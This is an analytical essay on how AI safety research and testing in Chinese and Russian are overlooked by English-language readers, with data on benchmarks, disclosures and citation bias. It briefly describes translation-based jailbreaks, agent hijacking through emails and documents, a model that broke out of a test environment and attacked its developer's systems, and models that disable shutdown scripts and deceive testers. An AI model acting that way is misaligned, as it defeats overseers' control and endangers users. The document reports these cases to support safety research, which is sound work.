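A model can be less safe in one language than in another. *All Languages Matter* (2023) reports tests of four widely used models in several languages. In one case, a model gave a safe answer in English and an unsafe one in Chinese. Those models are now old, but *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) still describes translation into less common languages as a way past safety filters designed mainly for English.

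*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 safety papers from 2020 to 2024, taken from the main conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the leading society for language-processing research. It found that the field concentrated on English and that the gap between English and other languages was growing. Even languages with plenty of training text, which normally include Chinese and Russian, received very little attention.

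Researchers seldom studied a language other than English by itself. Those who studied English often did not say so, which can lead readers to assume that a defence works in every language. Yong and colleagues recommended more work on safety tests, generating training data, and how far safety training in one language carries over to others.

Their sample leaves out the large machine-learning and security conferences, where much jailbreak research appears, and ends in 2024. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also criticises earlier reviews, including theirs, for lacking a formal procedure with explicit rules for including papers. That newer review focuses on African languages, which have far less training text than Chinese or Russian, so its findings may not apply to either.

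Yong and colleagues measured a "language gap" by counting the languages that researchers study. English readers' neglect of papers written in Chinese or Russian is a different problem, because a paper written in one language can report tests conducted in another.

| | Tests in English | Tests in Chinese or Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Paper in English | Most papers in Yong and colleagues' review | *All Languages Matter* |
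| Paper in Chinese or Russian | The Russian defence against reworded questions | SLAVA, the Russian test of political knowledge and values |

Too little testing in Russian harms people who use a model in Russian, and better tests would help them whatever language the researchers write in. When Russian papers are overlooked, the harm falls on researchers and officials who could have used the findings. Translating the article by Alekseevskaia and colleagues would help those readers, but it wouldn't add any test questions in Russian.

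The two problems occur together when people who know a country well write a test for it and describe the test only in their own language. Translating an English test is a poor substitute. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, warns that multilingual testing also has to reflect the culture, institutions and threats where people will use the model. For example, a question about forging a personal cheque is easy to translate into Chinese, but few people in China use personal cheques.

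According to *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, existing multilingual tests mostly check whether a model refuses harmful requests, so they miss cases where the model accepts a user's dangerous belief. For example, a user might write in Russian that wild mushrooms are safe if a silver spoon stays bright in the pot, then ask for a soup recipe. The request itself is harmless, so a test of refusals would be unlikely to cover it, but a model that supplies the recipe without correcting the belief could poison the user.

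English-language readers may not be missing many good tests, because *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open safety datasets, found a clear lack of datasets in languages other than English. In 2025 Ding checked three Chinese safety benchmarks for ChinAI's *Abandoned?* and found that two had gone well over a year without an update. Only CAICT was still publishing results regularly. He also found a newer benchmark, built with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, that includes jailbreak prompts.

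New Chinese tests continue to appear. 新华网's *大语言模型“安全体检”报告为AI治理提供参考* (2026) ("Large Language Model 'Safety Check-up' Report Offers a Reference for AI Governance") describes how a data company and Shanghai University of Finance and Economics evaluated models from around the world. They tested whether the models answered specialist questions in science and technology reliably and safely, and some models had several weaknesses in certain contexts. A foreign developer with many Chinese users would probably find the questions in such a test more useful than another survey of jailbreaks.

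### What officials consider dangerous

English-language readers can already find the main Chinese documents on AI risk. TC260 translates its own risk framework, and CSET, ChinAI and Concordia AI translate or summarise many others. These readers tend to miss how the rules work in practice. According to an English-language interview with the law scholar Zhang Linghan, which ChinAI points to, Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. A foreigner who reads TC260's long list of dangers might assume that China requires regular tests for them.

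English-language readers probably miss more of the Russian work, which seems to have no equivalent of ChinAI or Concordia AI. A foreign official who wants to compare FSTEC's order on AI in state information systems with European or American rules may have to read it in Russian. However, fewer people abroad need to read it, because sanctions and the withdrawal of Western companies have left little foreign business with Russian state bodies.

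### Untranslated or unpublished

Translation cannot help readers if a document doesn't exist. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, looked for safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The figures below come from China Economic Review, which relayed a Reuters report, except for the second and third rows, which are calculated by subtraction.

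| What SemiAnalysis found | Models | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result it could match to the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

31 models (3.6 percent) had a matching result. A search in English could have missed disclosures in Chinese, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Even if SemiAnalysis missed two results for every one it found, the total would be 93 models, or about 11 percent.

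The count is less informative about the safety of the models people actually use. A company may release several sizes of one model and test only the largest, and every release counts equally, however few people use it. The count also goes back to 2021, when the industry had hardly begun to publish safety tests for language models. The 813 models are those without a disclosure, and companies may have tested some of them privately.

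CAICT's anonymous results are a different case, because even a perfect translation would leave out the models' names.

Foreign testers can sometimes give English-language readers results that a developer has not published in any language. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined GLM-5.2, whose Chinese developer had reported no results on agent security. CAISI tried 31 public methods of hijacking an agent through emails, calendar events and documents. It chose the most effective method on one set of cases and measured it on another, which avoids the main weakness of the Russian jailbreak study.

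Chinese companies have recently begun to disclose more. Ma Jingjing (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that DeepSeek has published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax announced that its M4 model could break out of a test environment and attack the company's own systems, and restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version. DeepSeek's policy would not raise SemiAnalysis's count of results, but MiniMax's announcement might.

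### Judging a country's effort

The most serious mistake may be misjudging how seriously a country takes AI safety. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a common argument that America can't slow AI development unless China does, that China won't, and that America therefore can't. This argument makes American policy depend on understanding China, but Thompson found that many of the people who used it to defend America's strategy had just told him they weren't experts on China.

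Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that in September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed an American proposal to coordinate a slowdown as "fearmongering". In the same month TC260 published its warning about models that disable shutdown scripts and deceive their testers. These positions are compatible, since a government can worry about losing control of AI and still refuse to slow down. A reader who saw only the ministry's remark would underestimate the official concern, but might overestimate China's willingness to hold back after reading only TC260's framework.

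Readers needed no translator for either document, so language explains only part of such misjudgements. DeepSeek is a similar case. According to Stanford University's HAI research institute, some analysts had followed the company from early on and scientists around the world knew some of its methods, but people in the wider American discussion did not expect its success.

Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort. CSET warns that they miss work in fields dominated by companies or armed forces, which publish less. One company's safety grade doesn't represent its whole country's work either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. Mistral came last, although the European Union leads in AI safety regulation.

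A fair estimate of AI safety work in China has to include institutes' work, standards and recent company policies as well as English papers. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that Chinese companies are finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. For Russia, leaving out Russian-language work probably distorts the estimate more, because so much of the effort goes into secure software, standards and tests for domestic use. Including that work would still not reveal a public programme for testing models for loss of control.

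### Evidence from conservation and chemistry

Nobody has measured what English readers lose by ignoring AI safety research in Chinese and Russian, but researchers have studied similar losses in other sciences.

Amano and colleagues screened 419,679 non-English papers in 16 languages for studies of whether a conservation measure works. They found 1,234 such studies, compared with 4,412 in an English-language database that used the same criteria. A reader who used only the English studies would miss about 22 percent of the total (1,234 of 5,646).

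The missing studies often covered different places and animals. Adding the other languages increased the number of grid squares on the world map with evidence by 25 percent, from 952 to 1,190. It also added 32 percent more bird species, 9 percent more mammal species and 5 percent more amphibian species. But studies in ten of the 16 languages, including Russian and simplified Chinese, tended to have weaker designs than the English ones.

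The 22 percent figure probably doesn't transfer to methods for attacking or defending models, because a language model's parameters are the same in Moscow and London, and researchers in either city can discover the same weakness. Conservation depends on local evidence. For example, most information on Japan's endemic and threatened bats is available only in Japanese, according to *Growth of non‐English‐language literature on biodiversity conservation*. The comparison with conservation works better for tests tied to a country's slang, laws or common frauds, which people elsewhere are unlikely to write independently.

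Chemistry citations are evidence on a different question, whether foreigners use Chinese research they can already read. In *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) compared how often American researchers cite chemistry papers from China and from other foreign countries. They began with about 659,000 chemistry articles from 2000 to 2018, each by a team from a single country. Chinese articles received 48 percent fewer American citations (the regression coefficient was −0.662, and exp(−0.662) − 1 ≈ −0.48). The difference fell to 34 percent after they controlled for publication year, and to 24 percent after they also controlled for the journal.

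They then identified the chemists who had published most in 31 leading journals, and compared articles by those in China with similar articles by those elsewhere outside the United States. American researchers were 28 percent less likely to cite the Chinese articles. The gap was about half as large for Chinese chemists who had trained in the United States. There was no similar gap for researchers with Chinese names who worked outside China, so ethnic prejudice is an unlikely explanation. Personal contacts seem to matter more.

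Translation may not solve the problem, because American chemists cited these Chinese articles less even though they appeared in international journals. The study left out Chinese national journals, which Qiu and colleagues say only Chinese researchers cite much, so Chinese chemistry as a whole is probably neglected even more.

The 28 percent figure shouldn't be applied directly to AI safety. The discount could be smaller there because researchers share free preprints and find papers through social media, or larger because of political suspicion of Chinese AI. *Paper Tiger?*, a related study by Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, found that China has the largest home bias in citations of any major country, even after allowing for its size. Chinese safety articles are top-cited almost as often as American ones in Georgetown's figures, but this may be partly because Chinese researchers cite each other.

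### English research in China and Russia

Chinese and Russian specialists seem to miss little English-language research, judging by their articles' reference lists. A Chinese preprint site listed the review by Yong and colleagues within about a month of its release, and Yong and colleagues published the final version at a conference in Suzhou, China.

People who run AI systems without following the research may miss more. Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland (2016) report in *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science* that 54 percent of directors of protected areas in Spain identified language as a barrier. An engineer who installs a chatbot at a regional hospital in Russia may face a similar barrier. National-language surveys summarise English research, which makes them useful to such people but of little use to English readers.

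Summaries can also introduce errors, as Jiang and colleagues' survey did with mismatched generalisation. News reports reach readers faster but can also distort findings. The Russian agency ПРАЙМ covered SemiAnalysis's count on the day of the Reuters report, but in the headline of *Reuters* (2026) it accused Chinese AI giants of hiding the truth about safety tests. SemiAnalysis had found missing disclosures, which doesn't show that the companies were hiding test results.

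### Remedies

The easiest remedy is a better English abstract. Journals could ask authors to use a few sentences to name the models they tested, state the main result and say whether they set some test questions aside. English-language readers could then decide which articles were worth translating. With such an abstract, they would have seen that the Russian defence cut the attack success rate by 46 percentage points.

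Searching the journals systematically takes more work. Amano and colleagues had to screen about 340 papers for each useful study, which at two minutes per paper is more than 11 hours of reading. A language model could do the first sort with little human effort, leaving a bilingual researcher to check the promising articles, especially their methods and formulas. A search limited to the few Chinese and Russian journals that publish most of this research would be a sensible trial, because it would also show how many new results English readers are missing.

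Good tests are expensive because they need people who know the language and the country, but such tests can protect users directly. *SafetyPrompts* recommends following the example of datasets made with local people. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes an international benchmark, also available in Chinese, that grades systems from "Poor" to "Excellent". The grades are mostly relative to the best small open models, so "Good" means competitive with other systems rather than safe by a fixed standard.

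However, money for new tests may do more good in other languages. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) describes large gaps in models' abilities and safety outside a small group of dominant languages. Wealthy companies and state institutes can already pay for tests in Chinese. Russian has fewer such funders, and many smaller languages have almost none.

Naming the models in CAICT's results would help buyers in China and abroad and add almost no translation work. But the companies that register for the tests might stop if a bad grade became public. CAICT could give them a few months to fix a model before publishing its name, as security researchers often give software companies time to repair a flaw.

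Translating whole journals looks like the worst value. Many of the translated articles would be summaries of English papers, and the chemistry evidence suggests that foreigners would still underuse some of the original work. Joint projects and research visits cost more per person than a translated article, but they address this underuse more directly, because Chinese chemists with American training lost only about half as many American citations. Sanctions and political restrictions make such exchanges harder for Russian researchers, so better abstracts and selective translation are more practical for them.
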